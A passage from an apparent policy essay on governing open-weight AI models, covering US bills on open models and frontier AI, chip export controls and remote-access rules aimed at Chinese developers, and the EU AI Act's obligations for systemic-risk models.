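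Banning Chinese models would be disruptive because they are so widely used. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that these models handled close to 60 per cent of the text that passed through OpenRouter after Kimi K3's release, almost three times their share in January. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told them that America had to lead in open models. Hedlin likewise wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. Such models would give users an alternative, but they would not stop anyone from choosing a less safe one.

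The Open-Source AI Leadership Act takes the same approach. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to the use of American open models. The department would also have to publish assessments of models from foreign adversaries, covering censorship, data security, safeguards and help with weapons, and compare them with American models. As described by its sponsor, the bill would not ban foreign models or require developers to test their own models. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

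Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI, to require more reporting of safety incidents and add audits for systems that help build their successors. These duties would apply more naturally to companies that train frontier models than to people who download them.

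### What export controls can reach

Export controls work only where a supplier can withhold something. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right "chokepoints". The government could use export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because Anthropic controlled every user's access. Nobody has that control over a published model, but developers still need chips to train its successor.

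The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 reflected this limit. It would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department withdrew the rule in November 2026, noting that nobody had enforced it.

The department's replacement, issued on 16 November, deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore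 or Thailand, though American companies that meet reporting rules are exempt.

If each H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them would take roughly a year to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek V4-Pro. The rule would therefore make training a model of that size in one rented data centre slow but not impossible. A company could still use chips it already owned, chips made in China or smuggled ones. It could also find a method that needs less computing power, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5.

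American policy on selling chips directly to China has been less consistent. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, but none had been shipped. Congress was considering adding tighter limits to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

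Chip controls can lengthen the diffusion lag, so they support the policies in the table's slow-diffusion rows. But they take time to work, because a company can keep training on the chips it already has. They also weaken Chinese closed models as much as open ones, which suits Amodei's main purpose better than it suits a policy aimed at preventing misuse.

### The European Union's AI Act

European law regulates the most powerful open models more directly. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence must still respect copyright and publish the summary, but are exempt from the other two duties.

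The exemption ends when a model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Whether the model is open or closed, its developer must then evaluate it (including with simulated attacks), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't forbid publishing the weights, but a developer who publishes them has to reduce the risks beforehand because it cannot monitor the copies. Protecting the weights against theft also has little point once everyone can download them.

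The training-compute threshold may miss some of the strongest open models. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro's training compute was 3 per cent below it, and Kimi K2.5 used considerably less. GPT-4, a much weaker model from 2023, is well above it. But the European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding the extra duties by training just under the threshold.

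Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer of a closed model could comply by switching off access in Europe. The developer of an open model could take down its own files, but the copies on other people's computers would keep working.
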